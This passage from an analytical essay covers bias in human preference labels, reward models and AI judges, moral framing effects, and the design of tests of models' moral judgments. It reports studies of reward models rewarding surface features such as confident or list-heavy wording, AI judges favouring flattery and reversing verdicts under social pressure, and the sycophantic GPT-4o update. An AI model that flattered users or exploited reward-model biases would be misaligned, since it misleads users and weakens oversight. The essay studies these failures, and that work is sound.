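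A shared bias would also be harder to detect. Wu could measure the damage because he had kept the original test labels. If the same raters label both the training pairs and the test pairs, both sets contain the same bias, and a reward model that has learned that bias will score well. Wu's one-sixth and one-third figures come from random swaps, so they do not show how much shared bias a reward model can tolerate.

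### Comparing reward models with people

In the rewriting experiment described earlier, Bharadwaj and colleagues also scored the altered answers with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while participants had chosen it 33.7% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for participants. The models also favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs, much more often than the human judges, who in this case were three of the researchers.

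The models matched people more closely on lists, which both strongly favoured, and on flattery, where the models favoured the altered version slightly less often than people did. Despite the similar averages on flattery, the models and the human majority disagreed on about 41% of the pairs, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from coin tosses. On jargon they disagreed more than half the time, compared with about 49% for independent random choices made at the same rates.

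People slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average, but a strong reward model's choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time, and the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

A reward model can turn a moderate preference, like the one for lists, into a nearly constant one even when it fits the labels reasonably well. If raters choose a list 65.5% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry rule gives the list a reward lead of 0.64. The reward model would then score the list higher every time, even though raters would choose the plain answer about a third of the time. Any training method that keeps only the higher-scoring answer would always keep the list.

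The gap for jargon needs a different explanation, because the reward models' 47.5% is closer to the 54.4% in the training labels than to the participants' 20.9%. Much of the gap between the reward models and the participants may therefore be a difference between two sets of human judgments. The training labels came from ordinary answers, where technical terms often accompany expertise, while the participants saw rewrites with deliberately exaggerated jargon. A reward model that has learned to associate technical terms with good answers will make mistakes when the terms appear without the expertise.

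### Biases in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked public ones. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of about 170 or 480 words. An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer models did the opposite, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the usual bias towards length. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model rewards length just because raters usually do.

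Confident wording had a more consistent effect. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the models' accuracy in ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly. Even if a hedge weakens the claim, a hedged correct answer should still rank above a confident wrong one. The bias resembles the one Hosking and colleagues found in human raters, who missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

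Fein and colleagues also had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that the reward models otherwise got right. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Rewards also correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations were typically about 0.1, but some were 0.2 to 0.4.

Other rewording can affect scores too. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models lost substantial accuracy after minor changes that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking of the answers. Some did significantly worse than guessing.

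A reward model can reward several surface features at once, so penalising one may lead training to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter but also more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

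### AI judges

An AI judge can compare two answers without new labels from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their altered answers to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old models. These judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also chose long and vague answers more often than people did. Replacing the raters with these judges would have added a bias towards flattery that the raters did not show.

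Stronger judges seem less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured its influence on eight judges. The bias score was 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for one of the strongest, which still showed some bias.

Using several AI judges helps less than using several people, because the judges' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the number of independent votes in a panel with a standard formula from survey statistics:

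effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c),

where n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

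All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. On a different task, choosing the better of two AI answers, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

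Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes on the same kinds of sentence task. The comparison probably makes people look better than they are, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most of 100 people had given, so a mistake shared by most people would count as correct. The same would happen with moral labels if developers treated the majority's verdict as the truth.

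Wu also tested whether AI judges would stand by their choices. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their decisions. He then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

This looks much better than the human result in the swap experiment, but the models still had their earlier replies in context, whereas the participants had to rely on memory. When Wu had the models give a choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Some models were apparently checking the statement against the reasons they had written. Six others almost always caught the error even without those reasons.

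Social pressure was far more effective. In another condition, Wu correctly told the model which answer it had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that it should reconsider. The median model of the thirteen he tested properly gave in 91.4% of the time. This shows that a stated opinion can reverse an AI judge's verdict without any new reason. If the conversation being judged contains the user's opinion, that opinion might influence the judge too. The 91.4% figure doesn't estimate the error rate of AI labels, because an automated labelling system would not normally argue with its judges.

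### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a related problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

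The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users click under an answer. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also made other changes, including the use of memory and newer data, so the case does not show how much the buttons contributed.

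OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model shows how a developer's tests can share the bias of its training signal. The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

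ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these users favour agreement more than independent raters do, because a user with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that confirms it. They have not tested this, but a developer could by asking independent raters to judge the same answers.

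## When a wording effect is a mistake

Developers have to decide whether an influence of wording is an error before they try to remove it from their labels. A rater who takes a confident tone for accuracy has made a mistake, but one who prefers a considerate refusal to a contemptuous one may have good reason. Philosophers have long debated the related question of whether anyone should trust a moral judgment that would have changed if the case had been worded differently.

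### The argument from unreliability

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who later worked on the meta-analysis of framing effects by McDonald and colleagues, published a well-known argument against trusting such judgments in 2008. He was criticising reliance on moral intuitions, which are moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

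1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. If framing affects moral intuitions, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. Moral intuitions in those circumstances are therefore not justified without support from other beliefs.

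Someone who feels that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge may still be right, but needs a reason beyond that feeling to believe it. Most moral labels are open to the same challenge, because raters usually record a verdict without giving reasons.

The second step relies on consistency. If turning the trolley is wrong, it is still wrong when a narrator with a Scottish accent describes the case. If wording is as irrelevant as an accent, the verdict should also stay the same whether the description mentions killing one person or saving five. Someone who would condemn the act under one description and approve of it under the other must then be wrong at least once. Researchers can therefore detect an error without knowing which verdict is correct, which is useful because people disagree about ethics.

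### How often verdicts change

Demaree-Cotton objects that the second step is too strong. People trust their eyesight although it sometimes misleads them, so a small risk of error isn't enough to discredit a belief. Framing discredits a moral judgment only if it is sufficiently likely to have decided that judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong set no cut-off, but he considered a 45% chance of error clearly too high.

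She estimates this likelihood from the gap between groups. If 90% of people call an act right under one framing and 20% do under another, she infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 70% chance of answering differently under the other framing. Across 30 effects from published experiments, the average gap was 20 percentage points, so about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same. Only four gaps were larger than 30 points. She expects framing to matter even less for everyday questions on which people have firm opinions, because most of the experiments used strange and difficult dilemmas.

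However, almost none of these figures concern wording. Twenty-six of the 30 effects came from changing the order of the cases, and the other four from replacing "you" with a named stranger. Demaree-Cotton left out both the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments with "kill" and "save", because participants were not clearly asked for a moral judgment. The 80% may also be too high because, as explained earlier, a gap between groups gives only the minimum share of people who could have changed their answer.

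However, when framing changes a yes-or-no verdict, the verdict is wrong under only one of the two framings. If framing changes 20% of verdicts and both framings are equally common, at least 10% of all verdicts are wrong. Framing alone would have to change 90% of verdicts to guarantee Sinnott-Armstrong's error rate of 45%. These error rates are minimums, because people can also give the same wrong answer under both framings. Andow (2016) makes this point in *Reliable but not home free?* when he warns against treating consistency as reliability.

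In 2019, the philosopher Joshua May argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) criticised his estimates in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* and argued that framing would be a problem even if the estimates were correct.

Even a 20-point shift can change the label a case receives. Demaree-Cotton asks whether a person may trust a moral belief, whereas a developer combines many people's verdicts into a label. If every case in a dataset has the same framing, the shift always goes in the same direction. It would reduce a 90% majority to 70%, but it would turn a 60% majority into a 40% minority. A single case can also contain several influences. If three independent influences each left 80% of verdicts unchanged, only 51% would be unchanged by all three, although real framing effects may not combine so simply.

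It is also unclear whether most people change a fifth of their verdicts or a fifth of people change nearly all of theirs. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between. Developers could screen out a small group of very suggestible raters, but screening would do little if everyone is moderately suggestible.

### Changes in strength

Andow accepts for the sake of argument that framing rarely reverses a verdict, but argues that it can still change how strongly people hold it. He imagines John, who feels strongly that people should not claim benefits they aren't entitled to, but only weakly that the state should support people with certain disabilities. Jane has the same two beliefs with the strengths reversed. They would give the same yes-or-no answers but design very different benefit systems.

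Andow's evidence includes an experiment in which 25 people read a series of trolley cases starting with the most acceptable one, and another 25 read them in the opposite order. In four cases, the order shifted average ratings on a six-point scale, with effect sizes (d) of 0.74 to 0.95. But these results don't show a change in strength alone, because the average crossed the middle of the scale in three of the four cases, and Demaree-Cotton's figures for the same experiment show that the verdicts differed by 28 to 40 percentage points. The 2010 study of words for moral disapproval is better evidence for Andow's point, because most of its average ratings shifted without crossing the midpoint.

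A rating scale records these changes in strength directly. A single preference pair shows only which answer a rater chose, but the Bradley–Terry rule can recover strength from the share of raters who choose each answer. If a change in wording lowers the share who choose an honest answer over a flattering one from 80% to 60%, most raters still choose the honest answer, but its reward lead falls from 1.39 to 0.41. The trained model would then give up honesty for a much smaller gain in something else.

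Andow suggests that philosophers could avoid the problem by relying on the direction of an intuition and ignoring its strength. Developers could do this if they only needed to classify acts as right or wrong. But a reward model has to weigh honesty against kindness when the two conflict, so it needs to learn how strong each preference is.

### When wording carries information

The argument from unreliability also depends on the wording being irrelevant to the moral question, which is not always the case. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change was irrelevant in the four experiments that replaced "you" with a stranger's name. Readers know a lot about their own motives and abilities, and about how they would feel afterwards, but nothing about "Jim", so they may have good reasons to judge the two cases differently.

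Some wordings leave out information. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader might suppose that some of them could survive too. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of this research, cites a 1995 study in which framing effects disappeared when the problems were described more fully. It also cites a 1997 study in which people inferred different probabilities from wordings that seemed equivalent. Those people were in effect judging different cases, so their different answers need not have been inconsistent.

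A speaker's choice of words can also be a hint. A surgeon who mentions a 10% death rate rather than a 90% survival rate may be warning the patient, who can reasonably become more cautious. Raters may draw the same kind of inference from a moral case, without knowing that an experimenter chose the wording at random or that a template produced it. Their reasoning would be sensible, but the label would still reflect a hint that nobody meant to give.

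Wording can change which question people think they are answering. In an earlier experiment, Andow asked whether the death of the man on the footbridge "counts against" pushing him, and only 72% of participants agreed. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that the others thought they were being asked whether pushing him was wrong overall. When he ruled out such misreadings, agreement with statements of this kind rose to about 90%, roughly the same share as correctly answered a simple question about which of three people was the shortest.

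Andow found that judgments about which facts count for or against an act changed little, if at all, with framing. People may therefore agree fairly consistently about which facts matter, while framing affects how much weight they give those facts.

Clarity and courtesy are surface features, but they can improve the advice that raters judge. Advice on leaving a violent partner is less useful if the reader can't follow it, and a contemptuous tone may discourage the reader from asking for help again. The second step of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument therefore applies only when the wording doesn't change the facts, the question or the quality of what people are judging.

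### Would the rater stand by the difference?

One way to separate mistakes from reasonable preferences is to show raters both wordings and ask whether they stand by their different judgments. This follows from a principle of rational choice that *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) calls invariance. If people recognise two descriptions as equivalent when they see them together, they should make the same choice when they see them separately.

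Kahneman and Tversky give an example about money in which the mistake is clear. Most participants chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. Most also chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. 73% made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Together, the two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When the researchers offered the two combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

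**Lives saved or lost.** The answer to the disease problem is less clear. According to Kahneman and Tversky, people who discover that they gave conflicting answers are typically puzzled. After rereading both versions, they still want the sure option when the wording is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about lives lost, but they also want to be consistent. They accept that something is wrong but cannot say which answer to change.

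Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, reports the same conflict in his own reactions. He compares it to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer has recognised it, and suggests that each intuition may be stable even though the two contradict each other. However, participants in *Fallible but improvable* became more consistent when they saw equivalent cases side by side.

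The studies discussed here did not apply this test to the other three cases, so the answers below are predictions.

A bilingual rater who approves of pushing the man in English but not in Spanish would probably not defend the difference, since the language does not change what happens to the man. But this does not show which verdict is mistaken. If the rater misunderstood an English sentence, the Spanish verdict is better evidence of the rater's view. If reading in Spanish brings back a childhood rule that the rater has since rejected, the English verdict may be better evidence.

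Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help reading a partner's private messages, and two answers refuse for the same reason, one politely and one rudely. A rater who sees both would probably stand by a preference for the polite one. But if asked whether the chatbot was right to refuse, the same rater would probably agree that politeness should make no difference. The effect of politeness can therefore be legitimate in a label for overall quality but a mistake in a label for moral correctness.

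A rater might mark a false claim as false in a hesitant answer but not in a confident one. After seeing both answers, the rater would presumably judge the claim the same way in each, but could do so by accepting it in both. Comparing the answers reveals the inconsistency, but someone still has to check the claim. A rater might also defend the confident answer as better written, then change their mind on learning that the claim is false. Raters therefore need the relevant facts before they are asked whether they stand by a judgment.

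The test has weaknesses. People may give up a reasonable distinction to appear consistent. They may also invent a defence when an experimenter asks for one, as some of Wu's participants did for answers they had not chosen.

More seriously, a rater can stand by a prejudice. Someone who marks down advice written in African American English might insist that the lower rating is deserved. The label would then reflect their considered opinion, but a developer could still have good reason not to train a model on it.

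### Answers that change when the wording doesn't

Some of the difference between a person's answers is ordinary inconsistency. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* measures this inconsistency through kidney-allocation experiments, a setting close to preference labelling. Participants completed up to ten sessions. In each session, they saw about 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. The descriptions included the years of life each patient would gain and how long they had been waiting. Six of the pairs appeared in every session.

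The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. Participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. The averages and the spread between participants imply that a person asked twice about the same controversial pair would give different answers almost one time in five.

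This is close to Demaree-Cotton's average gap of 20 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. Random wavering affects both groups in a framing experiment equally, so it should not create a gap between them. The kidney study may not measure wavering alone. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their details to make repeated pairs harder to recognise, and some participants may have responded to the layout.

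Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice for all three controversial pairs. They were also less consistent when they seemed to value the two patients almost equally. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can choose either without any change in values, but the researchers point out that the decision still matters to the patients.

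Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found average rates of change between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. They also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail about the patients. Some participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case the developer should prefer the earlier ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is correct.

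### Which answer should a model learn?

Averaging the answers to two wordings can hide the preferences people expressed under each. In the disease problem, the share choosing the sure option would average 47% across the two wordings. A reward model trained on that average would rate the programmes almost equally, although each wording produced a majority for one of them. The average also depends on how many cases use each wording, which may be an accident of how the developer collected them. Averaging makes more sense when repeated answers to the same question vary randomly around a fairly stable preference.

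A second option is to use the answer that people give after more reflection. This works well when raters see both versions, recognise a mistake and settle on one answer. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments with philosophers suggest that reflection doesn't always remove the effect. *Framing Effects*, a set of university lecture notes, cites a 2020 study in which philosophers were susceptible to the disease problem, though they may have been less susceptible than other people to four other framing effects. A later answer also isn't necessarily more reflective, because people may be tired by then, as may have happened in Keswani's study.

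Both options assume that people have an underlying preference and that wording distorts it. Kahneman later argued that in some cases people have no such preference, and that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". On this view, people form a preference while answering, and the developer helps shape it by choosing the words. Better questions would therefore not reveal a true preference in those cases.

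According to the lecture notes, there isn't enough evidence to decide whether Kahneman is right about moral judgments. People probably don't construct all their moral preferences from scratch, since participants in the kidney study gave almost perfectly stable answers to the easy pairs. Constructed preferences are more plausible in close cases, where a small influence can decide the answer.

If preferences in close cases are constructed, the developer could choose a standard way of describing every case. Kahneman and Tversky discuss this solution and a second one, judging options by their expected results, which they think has some appeal when lives are at stake. But the two programmes in the disease problem have the same expected results, so someone who cares only about those could choose either programme under either wording without making a mistake.

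The remaining option is to record that the rater has no settled view. This is the most accurate label for people who see both versions, still want to give both answers and agree that they cannot both be right. It also distinguishes them from raters who are indifferent and from groups whose members firmly disagree. Any of these groups could produce the same 47% in ordinary labels.

A model may still have to act in such a case, just as a hospital has to give the kidney to someone. The developer or hospital would then need to choose a rule on other grounds, and should not present the result as what the raters wanted.

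## Testing a model's values against labels that wording can change

Suppose a developer tests a model's moral judgment on 100 short cases, each labelled with the majority verdict of a group of raters. In 15 of them, the wording reversed the verdict the majority would have reached from the facts alone. A model that ignores wording and judges the facts correctly every time disagrees with those 15 labels and scores 85. A mistake on any of the other cases would lower its score further. A model that has learned how wording sways people can score 100, and even if it got 14 cases wrong for other reasons, it would still score higher than the first model, with 86.

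Whether 15 changed verdicts in 100 is realistic depends on the cases. After correction for missing studies, the average framing effect is a split of about 55% to 45% between two wordings, so each wording moves support about five points from the midpoint. If support for the acts is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the test, this would change the majority verdict in about five cases out of 100, or about 11 with the uncorrected average. Reaching 15 would take a stronger effect or a test with many close cases. But even five changed labels can reverse the ranking of two good models, and the developer can't tell which labels are responsible, because each case appears in only one wording.

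### Comparing two shifts

A better test includes every case in at least two wordings with the same facts, options and reasons. Different people judge each version, so nobody feels pressure to be consistent, and the model judges each version several times in separate conversations. The tester then compares two numbers for each case:

human shift = share of people who approve under wording 1 − share who approve under wording 2

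model shift = share of the model's answers that approve under wording 1 − share under wording 2.

There are four possible outcomes. In the invented figures below, each pair of percentages gives the approval rate under the first wording, then under the second.

| Outcome | People | Model | Gap under wording 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steady | 70%, 70% | 73%, 72% | 3 points |
| Only people shift | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 10 points |
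| Only the model shifts | 70%, 70% | 85%, 45% | 15 points |
| Both shift | 60%, 40% | 61%, 39% | 1 point |

A test that used only the first wording would rate the last model highest, although it has copied the human wording effect almost exactly.

If people's answers and the model's both stay the same when the wording changes, this change of wording did not decide the label, and the model's agreement with the label is reasonable evidence that it has learned what people think about the case. If both stay the same but the model's answer differs from people's, this suggests that the difference is about the case itself.

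If a wording change shifts people's judgments but not the model's, the model may have learned the substance behind the labels without the bias. But a model that answers "no" to everything is just as steady, so the test also needs some changes that ought to matter. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models, now old, closely matched human ratings of 30 moral scenarios. But people considered it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The people were right to shift, because changing that one word reverses the facts. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) give a similar warning about decision-making in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. If people would defend their different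 judgments after seeing both versions, a steady model may also be missing something they value.

If rewording changes the model's answer but not these people's verdicts, the model has not simply copied them, and collecting better verdicts may not help. Its answer under either wording is also poor evidence of a learned value, because another wording would have produced a different answer.

If a change in wording shifts the model's judgments in the same direction as people's, the model may have learned the bias from its labels, or from ordinary text by people subject to the same influence. Testing the model before and after training on the labels would help to separate these explanations. The tester should also compare the shifts case by case, because the averages could match without any copying. For example, people might shift by 20 points on only one half of the cases, and the model by 20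 points on only the other half.

### An experiment close to this design

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared how changes to a moral dilemma shift the judgments of people and models. They started with dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule could prevent harm and made three kinds of change: spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, and replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker. They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options, and had 132 people judge 20 of the scenarios.

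Both people and models became more willing to break the rule. People shifted most when the victims were close to them (12 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefit (8 points), whereas most models shifted most when the benefit was spelled out. A model's agreement with people on the original scenarios did not predict whether its answers would shift as theirs did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of those scenarios, and the much less capable OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed the human ones more closely for two of the three changes, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

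These correlations are very uncertain. If the participants were divided equally among the four versions, at most 33 people judged each one, so chance alone could easily move the human shift for a single scenario by ten points or more, which is as large as the average shifts the researchers were measuring. The changes also altered more than the wording, since saving one's family is a different act from saving strangers. The experiment is better evidence that a model can do well on one kind of agreement and poorly on the other than it is of which model shifts most like a person.

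### Verdicts in different languages

Most other studies reword the cases only for models, so they can show whether a model's judgments change but not whether people's would too.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, in six languages. On one dataset, which has separate labels from speakers of each language, they scored the models by weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned verdicts. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. A developer who tested them only in English would overestimate how well they match speakers of the other languages.

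The low scores don't necessarily mean the models apply different values in those languages. A model that gave the same answer to every yes-or-no question would score about 0.33 on an evenly split test, so the models may often have misunderstood the Hindi cases or failed to answer properly. The models' stated reasons varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in the best model's explanations in every language except Hindi.

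A model can also read a dilemma in one language and reason about it in another. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used this to measure the effect of each language separately. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, judged 847 dilemmas from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models read each dilemma in English or Chinese and wrote their reasoning in English or Chinese, in all four combinations. Changing the language of the dilemma moved the share of verdicts that blamed the writer by 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning moved it by 7.2 points. The results were almost the same for 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese source.

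Individual verdicts changed more often than these averages suggest, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The highest share of verdicts that changed between language conditions ranged from 16% to 37%, depending on the model. But the models ranked moral values such as care and loyalty in nearly the same order across conditions. They mostly became stricter or more lenient, which a developer could correct more easily than a change in priorities.

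The cause of the shift is less clear. To get Chinese reasoning, Li and colleagues told the models to act as native Chinese speakers, which may have prompted them to imitate a Chinese person's views. Asking for English moral standards in Chinese reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English. The researchers point out that bilingual people shift between languages too, so the models' behaviour may not be a failure. Testing whether both shift or only the models do would require bilingual people to judge the same dilemmas in both languages.

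### Retelling a story and relabelling the options

Models' moral verdicts can also vary within one language. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. For each post, a model could assign fault to the writer, the other party, both or neither, or decline to judge.

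| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong" | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so the model replied freely | 55.0% |

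A test needs repeated runs, like those in the first row, to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Without them, trivial edits would seem to change one verdict in 13, although they changed no more than chance did. Retelling the story from another point of view had a much larger effect. It may also have changed what a reader would infer, because someone describing their own quarrel may be biased in a way that a neutral narrator is not. People's verdicts might shift for the same reason, but the researchers did not ask anyone to judge the retold versions.

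The last three changes left the story unchanged. The 55% is partly an artefact, because another model had to sort the free replies into verdicts, and about a fifth of those replies contained no verdict. The other two figures are harder to dismiss. If moving the instructions changes more than a fifth of a model's verdicts, a single score for its agreement with people depends heavily on how the tester set up the prompt.

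A flaw in an experiment's design can look like a moral preference in the model. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of participants, people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. An early study by Kazuhiro Takemoto found that language models broadly shared human preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the study with older models and found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the results. Some attributes also appeared more often under one label than the other. Suppose a model picks the first option 70% of the time regardless of its content, and the first option spares the younger group in 60% of scenarios. The model would spare the younger group 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) and appear to favor younger people. When Oh and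 Demberg balanced the scenarios, several of the apparent preferences disappeared in some models.

A later study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), tested 52 models and found that proprietary models and open models with more than ten billion parameters were relatively close to human preferences. Larger models may well be steadier when wording changes, but we can't tell that from how closely they match one set of human labels.

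### A bias that people did not share

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and models the same versions of moral questions. They first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. As Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A user deciding whether to report a colleague might therefore get opposite advice by asking "Should I report it?" and "Should I stay silent?" Wording influenced people somewhat, but they showed no such preference for "no". The pattern recurred with 474 new participants and with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

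The models also preferred doing nothing to acting, even when acting would help more people. People often have this omission bias too, but the models had it more strongly. Omission bias is a preference between two different choices, whereas the preference for "no" is a response to wording.

To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that training a model to give answers people like can create a bias that is absent from people's own moral judgments. Raters could easily miss this bias, because someone who reads a sensible-sounding "no" can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

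### "Moral" features that follow a word

Researchers can look for moral concepts in a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, approximates the model's internal state as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. Researchers may call a feature moral if it is active on moral text and inactive on neutral text. But moral test prompts often contain the word "morally", so the feature may respond to that word rather than to moral content.

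*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) varied the word "morally" and the moral content of phrases separately. It studied 14 open models with one to 14 billion parameters, seven of which had sets of features to examine. Some phrases described moral conduct, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others described things like a harvest. When the prompt ended in "is morally", the supposedly moral features were 70% to 99% as active on the descriptions of things as on the moral phrases. When the researchers removed the word, activity on the moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level. A developer who monitored these features to see whether a model was considering the ethics of a request would therefore mostly be detecting the word "morally".

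The models did distinguish moral matters from other kinds. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, such as morality, manners or prudence, they gave the same answer as human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. The features also captured little of the difference between good and bad versions of a phrase, so they may be a poor description of what the models represent.

Liga and colleagues found more useful evidence in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model, they removed the output of ten heads that influenced moral answers. Across 400 everyday scenarios from another dataset, this reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. These heads responded to what the scenarios described, but they contributed about as much to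 judgments of rudeness and imprudence as to moral judgments, so they are not specifically moral either.

### Predicting verdicts and moral competence

Some critics object to testing a model's values by its agreement with human labels, even if wording did not affect those labels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early researchers treated machine morality as a prediction problem. The best-known system, Delphi, learned from 1.75 million human moral judgments, made mostly by educated crowd workers in the United States. In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compare such a system to one that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The mathematical system would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. By the same reasoning, the model that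 scores 100 by copying 15 wording effects would not count as good at moral judgment.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty, the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. The paper recommends tests designed to expose imitation alongside those designed to confirm competence.

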